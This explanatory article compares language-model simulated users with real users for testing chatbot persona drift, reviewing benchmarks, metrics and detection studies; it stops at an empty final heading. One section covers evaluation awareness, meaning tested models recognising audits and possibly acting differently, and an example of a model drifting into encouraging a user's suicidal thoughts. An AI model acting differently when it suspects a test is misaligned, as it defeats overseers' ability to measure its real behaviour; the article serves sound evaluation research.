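# How language models playing users differ from real users, and which differences matter for testing persona drift

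## What is a simulated user, and how is it compared with a real one?

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with a chatbot. Developers use simulated users to test chatbots over many turns without recruiting people. A prompt usually gives the simulated user a goal and a persona, such as a customer or a patient, and a second model, the tested model, answers as it would answer anyone. Some of these tests check whether a chatbot keeps its usual character through a long conversation. Their results depend on how closely the simulated users behave like people, and simulated users resemble people poorly in several measurable ways.

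An invented pair of conversations shows the differences together. In both, a customer named Dana wants to return a desk lamp.

In the version typical of a real user, Dana opens with "hi need to send a lamp back". The assistant asks for a name and an order number, and she replies "dana kowalski, dont have the number". It then asks for an email address. Dana mistypes it, the assistant finds nothing, and she sends it again with "thats what i said". Before the return is settled, she asks "do you sell e14 bulbs". The assistant says the refund will take ten days. Dana writes "ten days??" and closes the window before the return is confirmed.

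In the version typical of a simulator, the user begins, "Hello! I'd like to return a desk lamp I ordered three weeks ago, as the switch has stopped working. My name is Dana Kowalski, my email is dana.kowalski@example.com, and I'd like the refund to go to my original card, please." When the assistant pulls up the wrong order, the user replies, "No problem at all! I believe that may be a different order. Could you please check for the desk lamp?" The user then accepts a ten-day wait and ends by warmly thanking the assistant for all its help.

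A *tell* is a measurable habit that separates simulated users from real ones. The second Dana has most of the known tells: she is polite, wordy and patient, spells well, and stays on her subject until the job is done. Two of the habits in the pair have names. *Front-loading* means giving in the first messages what a real user would reveal later or never. *Disengagement*, which only the first Dana shows, means leaving or giving up before reaching the goal. The contrast is less clear in real data, where many people write "thank you" and some simulators are curt. A tell is therefore a difference in rates, and a single message rarely shows whether a user is simulated.

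### The simulation loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test with all the usual parts of the loop. Somebody first writes an instruction for the simulated user. In one, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both figures. She is also in debt and sad today, but very brief.

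This text goes into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) of the language model that plays the user, which was GPT-4 in the original version. The tested agent never sees it. The user model writes an opening message, and the agent looks up orders through software tools, follows a written shop policy, and replies. The program adds the reply to the chat history and gives the whole history to the user model, which writes the next message. The conversation ends when the user model produces a fixed stop marker. The program then checks whether the shop's database has reached the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the figures Mei asked for.

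τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor τ²-bench also lets the user operate tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour on the user's side. The arrangement of two models talking to each other is still standard: *T1-Bench* (2026) uses it across a range of service domains, with no person involved while the test runs.

Stop rules differ between studies and limit what each study can find. Some simulators can end the conversation at any point, some must continue for a set number of turns, and nearly all conversations have a maximum length. For example, a simulator that can't leave before its fourth message can't give up after its second, whatever the assistant does.

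### Persona drift, and why testers simulate

Persona drift is a model's shift during a conversation away from the character it shows by default or has instructions to keep. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved further from its ordinary helpful character as the conversation went on, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

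Their larger experiment tests drift using only the loop. For each of four subjects (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI), they wrote five personas and had a model draft twenty topics per persona. A strong language model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, while the tested model had no system prompt. They repeated this with three different models as the user, in case one behaved unusually, and tracked the drift inside the tested model. A person read every transcript to check that it sounded natural. This check is much looser than a comparison with real users, because a transcript can sound natural and still be of a kind that real users seldom produce.

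As the Llama example also shows, simulation is appealing partly because nobody should expose a person in real distress to a model to find out whether it encourages suicide.

Cost is the more everyday reason to simulate users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people work through τ-bench retail tasks and expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, one pass through all 165 tasks takes roughly 25 hours of paid time, which a developer has to pay for again after changing the model. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting people also makes comparisons hard to repeat. Repetition matters because an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. When Yao and colleagues ran the same retail tasks repeatedly, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of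 the time on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. A person who repeated a task eight times would be new to it only on the first attempt.

### Giving people the simulator's task

The most direct comparison has people do the simulator's job. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for all 165 tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants, to play the customers described in the task instructions. Three separate batches of people covered all the tasks, so the differences between batches give an idea of how much people vary. Participants typed into a chat window, entered a stop command when they thought they had finished, and then filled in a survey about whether the agent had succeeded and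 how the exchange had felt. Thirty-one language models played the same customers: 18 commercial models, 9 open ones, and 4 trained specifically to imitate users or human style. The people and the models all talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

From the users' messages they computed rates in four groups: communication style, how much information users give and how early, how users ask questions and express doubt, and signs of frustration, accusation or a change of plan. Each rate then becomes a similarity score. If *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* the human one, the score is

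2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100.

Suppose people wrote "please" in 10% of messages. A simulator would score 50 if it wrote "please" in 30% of messages, but also if it wrote it in 3.3%. The score shows the size of a gap but not its direction, which has to be found from the raw rates. The study also compares how often the agent succeeded with people and with simulators, and the survey ratings that each gave.

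The strength of this design is that only the user changes, while the task, agent and scoring stay the same, so a difference in the agent's success rate has few other explanations. The weakness is that paid role-players are not customers. They have no real problem to solve and no money at stake, they get their details from the same sort of instructions as the simulator, and they are there to finish the task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that acting as a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. Their quality control may add to the problem. They kept only conversations that a model judged to be good role-play, and one criterion was reasonable effort to complete the task, which an impatient customer might well fail. The role-players are therefore probably more patient and forthcoming than real customers, and the measured gaps between simulated and human users on those two traits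 are more likely too small than too large.

Instructions such as Mei's raise another difficulty because they specify the user's mood. Seshadri and colleagues removed cues about behaviour and identity before giving 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the participants' manner was closer to how they would naturally behave.

### Giving simulators the goals of real users

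Chat logs record conversations with people who have real needs. The usual source is *WildChat* (2024), for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered two free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Users did not need an account. The chatbots collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and a later release runs to July 2025. A researcher can summarise what the user wanted in a real conversation, give the summary to a simulator as its goal, and compare the new conversations with the originals.

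Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a framework called realsim on this idea. They selected 1,000 English dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, in 16 domains from cybersecurity and nutrition to job applications and song writing. A model summarised each user's aim in fewer than 20 words, leaving out personal details. Seven simulators then pursued the same aims with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. One was a user language model, trained on real users' messages to write the user's side. The other six came from three ordinary models, each set up once as "a human user" and once with a persona made up to suit the task. In the prompt for these six, the researchers reminded them that people make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages, but warned them not to overdo it. These six had to continue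 until the fourth turn, and no conversation went past the tenth.

The comparison covers eight dimensions:

- what the user is asking for at each turn (intent)
- praise, complaint and requests to try again (feedback)
- emotion
- personal details disclosed (identity)
- what the user seems to know about the subject (knowledge)
- length
- readability and vocabulary (linguistics)
- language errors

Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions for most of these. For labels such as emotions, they use total variation distance, which is the share of labels that would have to change for the two sets to match.

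Researchers have to compare sets of simulated and real conversations rather than matching them one by one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues observe that once the new assistant answers differently from the old one, the log of the real conversation no longer shows what the user should say next. They also warn that a population of simulated users can look right on average while individual ones pursue the wrong goal or ignore a constraint.

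Deciding how much detail to put in the simulator's goal is difficult. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a user language model on WildChat. They found that a simulator given a fully specified goal just repeats it, while one given no goal is hard to direct towards a task, so they used a summary of the overall aim. The simulator must then invent the details that a real person would already have, and it may invent too many or the wrong ones.

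Logs are biased because they contain only people who chose to write. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and Zhao and colleagues think most of its users had ties to the IT world. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid saying on a site with registration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of irregular traffic late in the newer release and uses only conversations from before September 2024. For work on drift, a bigger problem is that most conversations are short. WildChat conversations average about two and a half exchanges, and only 3.7% go beyond ten, so there is the least evidence on real users in the long conversations that matter for testing drift.

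For realsim, Liu and colleagues selected dialogues with at least four turns on a single task, and sometimes cropped out turns on other subjects. Their data therefore cannot show how often people change the subject or how many leave after two messages. WildChat's users also talked to different assistants, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulators talked to GPT-4o-mini. If the simulators sound more satisfied, part of the reason may be that they had a better assistant.

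### Same-prefix comparison

A same-prefix comparison limits how far simulated and real conversations can diverge by comparing only one message. The simulator receives the opening of a real conversation and writes the next user message, which the researcher compares with the one the person wrote. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave models the first user message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat conversations and had them write the user's second message, or indicate that the user would have stopped there. They scored the result on 21 measures of style, vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and separately on whether the model ended the conversation when the person did. Because nobody can guess a stranger's next message exactly, they also had 12 people attempt the same task on 1,273 turns, which gave a fairer standard than a perfect match.

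This method gives the cleanest comparison of the three for a single reply, because everything before the compared message is identical. It covers only that reply, so when the conversation is cut after the first exchange, it cannot capture irritation that builds over a dozen turns. The real opening also gives the simulator a sample of the person's style to copy, which it lacks when it has to start a conversation itself. Because the tested model never answers the simulated message, the method can show whether the user's side of a drift test is plausible, but not whether the model drifts.

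### Level and sensitivity

Same-prefix comparison can answer one question that averages cannot, because the researcher can sort the openings by what the assistant has just done. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, sorts WildChat replies into those that challenge a position the user has stated and those that endorse it. Pushback means that the next user message doubts or rejects what the assistant wrote, or insists on the user's own position. For people and for simulators separately, she computes

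Δ = P(pushback after a challenge) − P(pushback after an endorsement),

and the difference between the two, *D* = Δ(simulator) − Δ(real), is what she calls the stance gap.

The *level* of a behaviour is how often a user does it, and its *sensitivity* is how much that rate changes when the assistant behaves differently. A simulator can match people on one and not the other. Suppose people push back after 30% of the assistant's challenges and 10% of its endorsements, and the two kinds of reply are equally common. A simulator that pushes back after 20% of each matches the human level but has no sensitivity, so its *D* is −20 percentage points. Another that pushes back after 50% of challenges and 30% of endorsements does so twice as often as people do overall, but its *D* is zero because it responds to the assistant's stance as strongly as they do.

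The measure is based on observational data, and assistants do not challenge users at random, so the users they challenge may differ from the rest in other ways. Huang's main figures also exclude users who did not reply.

Both of the large studies above mostly compare how often simulated and real users show a behaviour on average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, for instance, count frustrated words across all of a user's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A drift test also depends on how users react to what the model has just done. When a tested model begins to turn strange, a person may object, play along or leave, and that choice affects what the model does next. A simulator could match people on every average and still write the same kind of message whether or not the model had turned strange. The test would then be following a conversation that no real user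 would have had.

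## How easily can people, classifiers and the tested model recognise a simulated user?

A simple classifier tells simulated users from real ones more than 90% of the time when given a description of how the user behaved over a whole conversation. Trained human judges do even better when an ordinary chat model plays the user, although one simulator trained on real customers fooled them. How often the tested model recognises a simulated user is less clear, but it matters more for a drift test because the model may behave differently if it identifies the conversation as a likely test.

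### Comparing two populations of users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. Each of 24 simulators received the users' goals and pursued them with the same assistant. Two simulators were models trained to imitate users, and the other 22 were ordinary models prompted to do so.

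They then had a language model describe the behaviour of every user, real or simulated, on six facets:

- requests: how fully the user specifies them and splits them across messages
- responses: how the user reacts to the assistant's answers
- context: what background the user gives, and when
- communication style: tone, length, formatting and courtesies
- the function of each message, such as asserting, accepting or thanking, under a scheme called DAMSL
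- the type of each message, such as "inform", "negate" or "goodbye", under a simpler scheme called SGD

The describing model had to leave out words about the subject matter. Another model turned each full description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 500 groups, each representing one way of behaving. *P*(*c*) is the share of real users who fall in group *c*, and *Q*(*c*) is the same share for simulated users.

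The gap between *P* and *Q* can be measured in two directions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward: KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × ln(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*))

backward: KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*c*) × ln(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*))

Suppose every user is either terse or friendly. Real users split evenly between the two, while a simulator is terse in 2% of conversations and friendly in 98%. The forward divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98), or about 1.27. The backward divergence is 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.5) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.5), or about 0.60. The forward divergence is larger because the simulator is almost never terse, although half of real users are. A high forward divergence is therefore a sign that the simulator misses behaviour common among real users.

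Now suppose that 98% of people are terse and the simulator splits evenly. The two values swap, so the forward divergence is 0.60 and the backward divergence is 1.27. Half of the simulator's conversations are now of a kind that people rarely have, so a high backward divergence is a sign of invented behaviour.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of failure in one number by comparing *P* and *Q* with their average. It is 0 for identical populations and about 0.69 for populations that don't overlap. Both examples above give 0.18.

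### How large the gap is

Two groups of real users also differ somewhat, so Mehri and colleagues compared the WildChat users with other WildChat users who had similar goals. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. On coding, the best simulators, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored about 0.25, and the worst scored 0.61. Gaps were wider on writing, where the best ordinary model scored 0.47. The user language model from Naous and colleagues scored 0.41, but it was trained on WildChat and may have seen some of the same conversations. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model was closer than the 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

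Forward and backward divergences were nearly equal for most simulators, so neither missing real users' behaviour nor inventing behaviour clearly dominates. The published values of these two measures are useful only for comparing simulators with each other, because they are inconsistent with the published Jensen–Shannon divergence. That divergence cannot exceed a quarter of their sum, which for GPT-5.4 on coding is about 0.13 (a quarter of 0.53), yet the reported value is 0.25. The smoothing that the researchers applied to avoid dividing by zero probably caused the discrepancy.

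Simulators resemble people much more in what they ask for than in how they write. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.13 for requests alone but 0.55 for communication style, where a lower score means closer to people.

For each simulator, Mehri and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones by their embeddings. It correctly labelled 90.9% to 99.6% of held-out conversations, depending on the simulator. The simulators' prompt already included the same reminders about how people write as realsim's prompt, so those reminders were not enough to remove the differences the classifier detected.

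Some of the accuracy may come from the set-up. As in realsim, the simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did. The simulators also had to send a stop marker, which no real user types, once they had reached their goal. The descriptions of behaviours that Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly invented include phrases such as "direct termination", so they probably reflect the marker.

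Many of the simulators also behave alike. Of 552 comparisons between two simulators, 30% gave a divergence below 0.10, and models from the same family were usually the closest. Lu and colleagues ran their drift test with three simulators as a precaution, but if simulators share habits, their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen with people. Mixing dissimilar simulators brings the simulated population somewhat closer to real users.

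### What simulators miss and invent

Mehri and colleagues picked out the words most typical of the descriptions of groups dominated by either real or simulated users. They published this analysis only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding.

- *Missed:* terse and compressed messages, purely transactional exchanges, and authoritative commands.
- *Invented:* frequent thanks, greetings and farewells, steady enthusiasm, and phrases such as "thanks awesome" and "formal pleasantries".
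- *Captured well:* asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions, and pointing out errors.

The simulator can therefore disagree about code. It fails to reproduce people who treat the assistant as a tool.

These differences nearly disappear if researchers embed the conversations themselves instead of the descriptions. On coding, the divergence for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 0.43 to 0.04, which makes it look almost human and puts it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulator received its goals from the real conversations, so both sets of text cover the same subjects in much the same vocabulary, which hides the difference in behaviour.

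The procedure gives a low difference score when it compares two sets of real users, which is evidence that the describing model doesn't exaggerate small differences. Fifteen people also checked the groups by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, two of which came from the same group. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### A Turing test in customer service

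Human judges face a different task because they read the messages themselves. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from a Chinese mobile app where automated agents answer customers' questions for merchants such as clinics and car dealers. The researchers first trained a simulator, also called TRACER, to imitate real customers' messages. They then trained it on whole conversations, rewarding it for following the course and outcome of the real ones.

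The Turing test paired each of 500 sampled real sessions with a simulated one that used the same customer profile. Ten trained annotators tried to pick the human conversation from each pair. They were right more than 98% of the time when the simulator was a general model. Against TRACER, they were right 61.8% of the time after its first stage of training and 49.5% of the time for the finished version with 7 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing.

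The judges also ticked reasons for finding a conversation non-human, and could tick several. The table shows the share of conversations that received each reason. Doubao is a family of ByteDance models, and its character version is made for role-play.

| Reason | Gemini | Doubao Pro | Doubao Character | TRACER, first stage | TRACER, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfection | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
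| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 61.8% | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Sentences too neat | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Too polite | 0.4% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"No human imperfection" means perfect grammar and punctuation, with no typos, filler words or colloquial phrases. These percentages are weaker evidence than the detection rates, because the judges chose their reasons from a fixed list and had read a guide to the usual signs of AI, which primed them to notice missing typos. There are also no matching figures for real customers, some of whom write neatly and cooperate.

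The low figures for politeness are more surprising, since the guide also listed excessive politeness as a key sign. Mehri and colleagues found that thanks and pleasantries were prominent among the habits Gemini invented. The two results come from different languages, tasks and prompts, so they don't contradict each other. Simulated users may also be politer on average without any one conversation being polite enough to give them away.

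A simulator can also pass for human and still behave unlike real users. In the real sessions, 51% of customers left their contact details. After its first stage, TRACER already looked human to the judges in many pairs, but only about 12% of its simulated customers left their details. With the finished version, about 50% did. A tester who checked only whether the transcripts looked human could have accepted the earlier version and got badly wrong results about how customers decide.

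### Does the tested model notice?

The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, and the judges knew that one conversation in each pair was fake. A tested model has neither advantage. It sees a single conversation, and nobody asks it whether the user is real. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. They have studied it mostly with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates both the user and the software around the tested model.

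Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test that a scenario needs, such as giving the model access to sensitive information, from avoidable ones, such as implausible user behaviour. It adds a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. Together, the filter and rewritten scenarios produced a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude models said they were in a test. The filter also covers fake software outputs and obvious traps, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of more plausible user behaviour alone.

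An experiment that tried to make only the user's messages more realistic had a disappointing result. For *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme showed a base model, one not trained as an assistant, many real opening messages from WildChat, each with a short description, so that it could write a realistic message to fit a new description. They let the Petri auditor request such messages during 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the audits with real conversations in which users were in odd or vulnerable situations, and picked the more realistic of each pair. If the audits were indistinguishable from real conversations, they would win half the time.

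When audits were judged on the first message alone, they won 23% of comparisons without the generator and 47% with it. When they were judged on the whole conversation, the generator did not improve their win rate. The judge's written reasoning suggests this was because other giveaways remained. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the generator and 7% with it, but still often cited the harmful nature of the scenario and a story that escalated too tidily. It wrote that people in real crises "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc".

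A tidy story is probably a more useful clue than harmful content. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it also often cited harmful content, but rarely a tidy story. Drift tests that simulate a person in growing distress are likely to have both features, even if the simulator imitates typos well.

The win rates need caution because Menon showed that Sonnet 4.5 favours whichever conversation comes second, by 30 to 43 percentage points. When the same model scored conversations one at a time, no simulated conversation outscored any real one, yet in pairs it preferred the simulated one 28% to 45% of the time. Menon tested whole conversations about coding, but if the bias also affects judgments of single messages, a win rate of 47% may make the generator look better than it is.

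Unlike that experiment, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the tested models as judges, asking them to compare standard Petri audits with real transcripts. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the audit more realistic in 14% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Current models can therefore recognise most of these tests when asked, though the figures don't show how much of this is due to the simulated user's style.

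Other parts of a test can matter a lot. Anthropic reports that, in a separate set of audits for cheating on tasks, giving the auditor material from real deployments raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so a more realistic test does not always give a different result.

Models can also detect tests without comparing two transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether single transcripts came from a test. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the questions was about spontaneous phrasing and informal tone, but most of the test transcripts were short question-and-answer exchanges, so the results are only weak evidence about simulated users. The ratings also varied with the model that wrote the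 assistant's replies, so recognition doesn't depend on the user's messages alone.

Models rarely mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The rate averaged 2.7% when the experimenters' hints came in the user's messages and 0.9% when they came in software outputs. This difference is only weak evidence that models examine users' messages more closely than software outputs, because the experiment varied where the hint appeared, not how human the user sounded.

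A model may also recognise a test without writing about it. This *evaluation awareness* can show up in internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that these activations separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, though the separation could reflect differences in topic or format, and it doesn't show that the models act on it. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the answers models give when asked as closer to an upper bound, and for simulated users the range between the two is wide. A model that never questions the user during a drift test might therefore still have identified the simulation if asked.

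## How does their writing differ in politeness, length and spelling?

Simulated customers use polite words two to three times as often as people playing the same customers. Most simulators also write several times as many words as real chatbot users, and several make far fewer spelling and grammar errors, although GPT-5.2 may be an exception. Software can count all three, but the results depend on how politeness, length and errors are defined.

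### Politeness

Zhou and colleagues count a message as polite if it contains an expression such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry". By this measure, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages on τ-bench were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. The human rate depends partly on the tasks. On a subset of 50 tasks, 11.0% of people's messages were polite, compared with 44.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

A word list measures politeness only roughly. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant wrote "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", which counts as polite because it contains "sorry". A polite request with none of the listed words is missed. These errors affect the counts for both people and simulators, so they probably don't explain a threefold gap, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

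The people in that study all lived in the United States, where customs of politeness may be unusual. Seshadri and colleagues recruited more widely, in nine groups. Six were American, with White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English each divided into three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 members, and each person attempted four of the 18 retail tasks, two harder and two easier. GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation and also played the simulated customer. The instructions asked participants to converse as they normally would and gave no cues about manner.

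The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, used polite expressions in 39.2% of messages, compared with 19.9% for people. Every group of people had a rate well below the simulator's, from 15.6% among the youngest White Americans to 24.0% among the oldest Black Americans. Politeness rose with age in both American populations, while the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian groups all fell between 18.7% and 21.4%. Nationality therefore explains little of the gap, at least among people who are proficient in English and chatting in it. The simulator's rate varied more, from 39.2% in this study to 49.0% in another that used different instructions, tasks and word lists.

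A much larger gap appears in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), by Wang, Geng and colleagues. In the study, 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill with a chatbot. GPT-4o then labelled the user's side of each conversation, taken as a whole, as polite, neutral or impolite. It labelled 99.84% of the simulated conversations polite, but only 4.71% of the human ones. It labelled nearly all the other human conversations neutral, and 0.14% impolite.

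The 4.71% figure is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for single messages. If 15% of messages contained a polite word and those messages fell at random, nearly half of all four-message conversations would contain at least one. Either GPT-4o didn't label a conversation polite for a single "thanks", or these participants were much less polite than the people on τ-bench. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the low figure, because a manual check agreed with 99.5% of a sample of GPT-4o's politeness labels.

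All these participants were volunteers or paid recruits with assigned tasks. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, including customer-service chats in which people had their own money at stake. Language models received a customer's history and the context of the chat, and wrote the customer's next message. The models used more politeness markers and hedging (phrases that soften a statement) than the real customers. They also did more to avoid blame, control emotion and save face.

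The models' typical phrases included "could you", "I would like" and "may I ask", while the customers' typical words included "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up". This comparison mixes tone with subject, since a polite customer also needs the word "refund". On the other hand, the researchers had removed hate speech and other harmful content from the records, so the real customers may have been ruder than the data show.

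Politeness also changes as a conversation goes on. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz counted polite words in the English conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first removed conversations that scripts had probably produced, which left 295,000 of 777,000. People's use of "please" rose steeply early in the conversation and then fell, and their thanks became more frequent up to the fourth message. Comparing overall politeness rates is therefore fair only if the human and simulated conversations are about equally long.

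### Length

The clearest difference in length on τ-bench is that simulators rarely write very short messages. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's. On their similarity scale from 0 to 100, these rates score about 7, while the politeness rates score about 48. When the agent in one return task asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o put the same details into a full sentence and added another about not remembering the order number.

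In open-ended chats, prompted simulators write much more than real users. In the real conversations that Liu and colleagues selected, users wrote an average of 150 words. Given the same goals, the study's six prompted simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, although most sent no more messages than people did. Dividing the average words by the average number of messages gives about 21 words per message for real users and between 60 and 300 for these simulators. All three models wrote more when they had a persona tailored to the task than when the prompt just called them "a human user". For GPT-5.2, the tailored persona raised the total from 659 words to 2,102.

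The user language model wrote 90 words per conversation, fewer than people did. This is weak evidence about the effect of its training, because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and made it rewrite any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. The limit prevents long messages, but it also rules out answers such as "yes".

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in the planning tasks. Their simulated users averaged 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, compared with 37 for people.

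Seshadri and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their simulated customer averaged 13.4 words per message, and the human groups averaged between 11.2 and 14.8. But similar averages can hide a difference in how many messages are short. Someone who answers "yes" three times and then writes 49 words averages 13 words per message, as does someone who writes 13 words every time. Seshadri and colleagues did not report the share of short messages, so we can't tell whether this explains why their result differs from Zhou and colleagues'. Wordiness also depends on the task, since a simulated customer answering an agent's specific questions has less room to ramble than one planning a holiday.

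### Spelling and grammar

In the TRACER test by Chen and colleagues, a lack of typos was among the most common reasons annotators gave for identifying general models as non-human. The best direct counts of errors come from realsim, in which Liu and colleagues ran users' messages through LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. They reported an error rate of 9.17 for real users and about 2 to 3 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, an open model from Google. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona scored 9.91, slightly above real users.

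The published table does not give the unit for errors, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 matches people. Liu and colleagues describe counting the errors in users' messages and comparing the counts as whole numbers, which suggests the unit is errors per conversation. If so, a simulator that writes four times as much has four times as many chances to make a mistake. The last column below adjusts for this by dividing average errors by average words.

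| User | Words per conversation | Published error rate | Errors per 100 words, if the rate is per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | 6.1 |
| User language model | 90 | 10.77 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 2.00 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, tailored persona | 412 | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 524 | 2.95 | 0.6 |
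| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 9.91 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 6.52 | 0.3 |

The published error rate probably doesn't allow for length. In that case, GPT-5.2 with the generic persona makes about a quarter as many errors per word as people do, and the other prompted simulators make about a tenth as many or fewer. If the rate does allow for length, GPT-5.2 matches the human average. Either way, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 make fewer errors per word than people, even though their prompt said that people make typos.

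The checker also counts more than typos as errors. Such tools compare text with a dictionary and a list of patterns, so they can flag a missing capital letter or an unfamiliar product name as well as a misspelling. They often miss a wrong word that is spelled correctly. Liu and colleagues call the results "potential errors" and do not break them down by type. A simulator that imitates casual writing by dropping capital letters could therefore get a similar score to a person who types carelessly, even though their mistakes differ.

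Some evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation affects the error count. Across the 16 domains in realsim, the prompted simulators tended to have more errors where real users also had more, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.73. Technical terms and names that the checker doesn't recognise would produce this pattern, but some subjects could also lead both people and models to write more loosely.

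Missing punctuation distorts the readability scores too. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates a text's difficulty from its words per sentence and syllables per word, and lower scores mean easier reading. Real users scored 11.36, and all the prompted simulators scored between 6.38 and 9.29 except GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona, which scored 12.14. Three sentences typed without a full stop score higher than the same words with punctuation, so punctuation may explain part of the gap, though the simulators' messages may well be easier to read.

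Punctuation alone can help distinguish simulated users from real ones. On the subset of 50 τ-bench tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% of people's. Zhou and colleagues don't treat dashes as proof of formality, so they also used a classifier trained to recognise formal writing. It rated 70% of the messages from a simulator with the standard prompt as formal, compared with 52% of people's, which is a modest difference.

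### Shifted averages and lost variety

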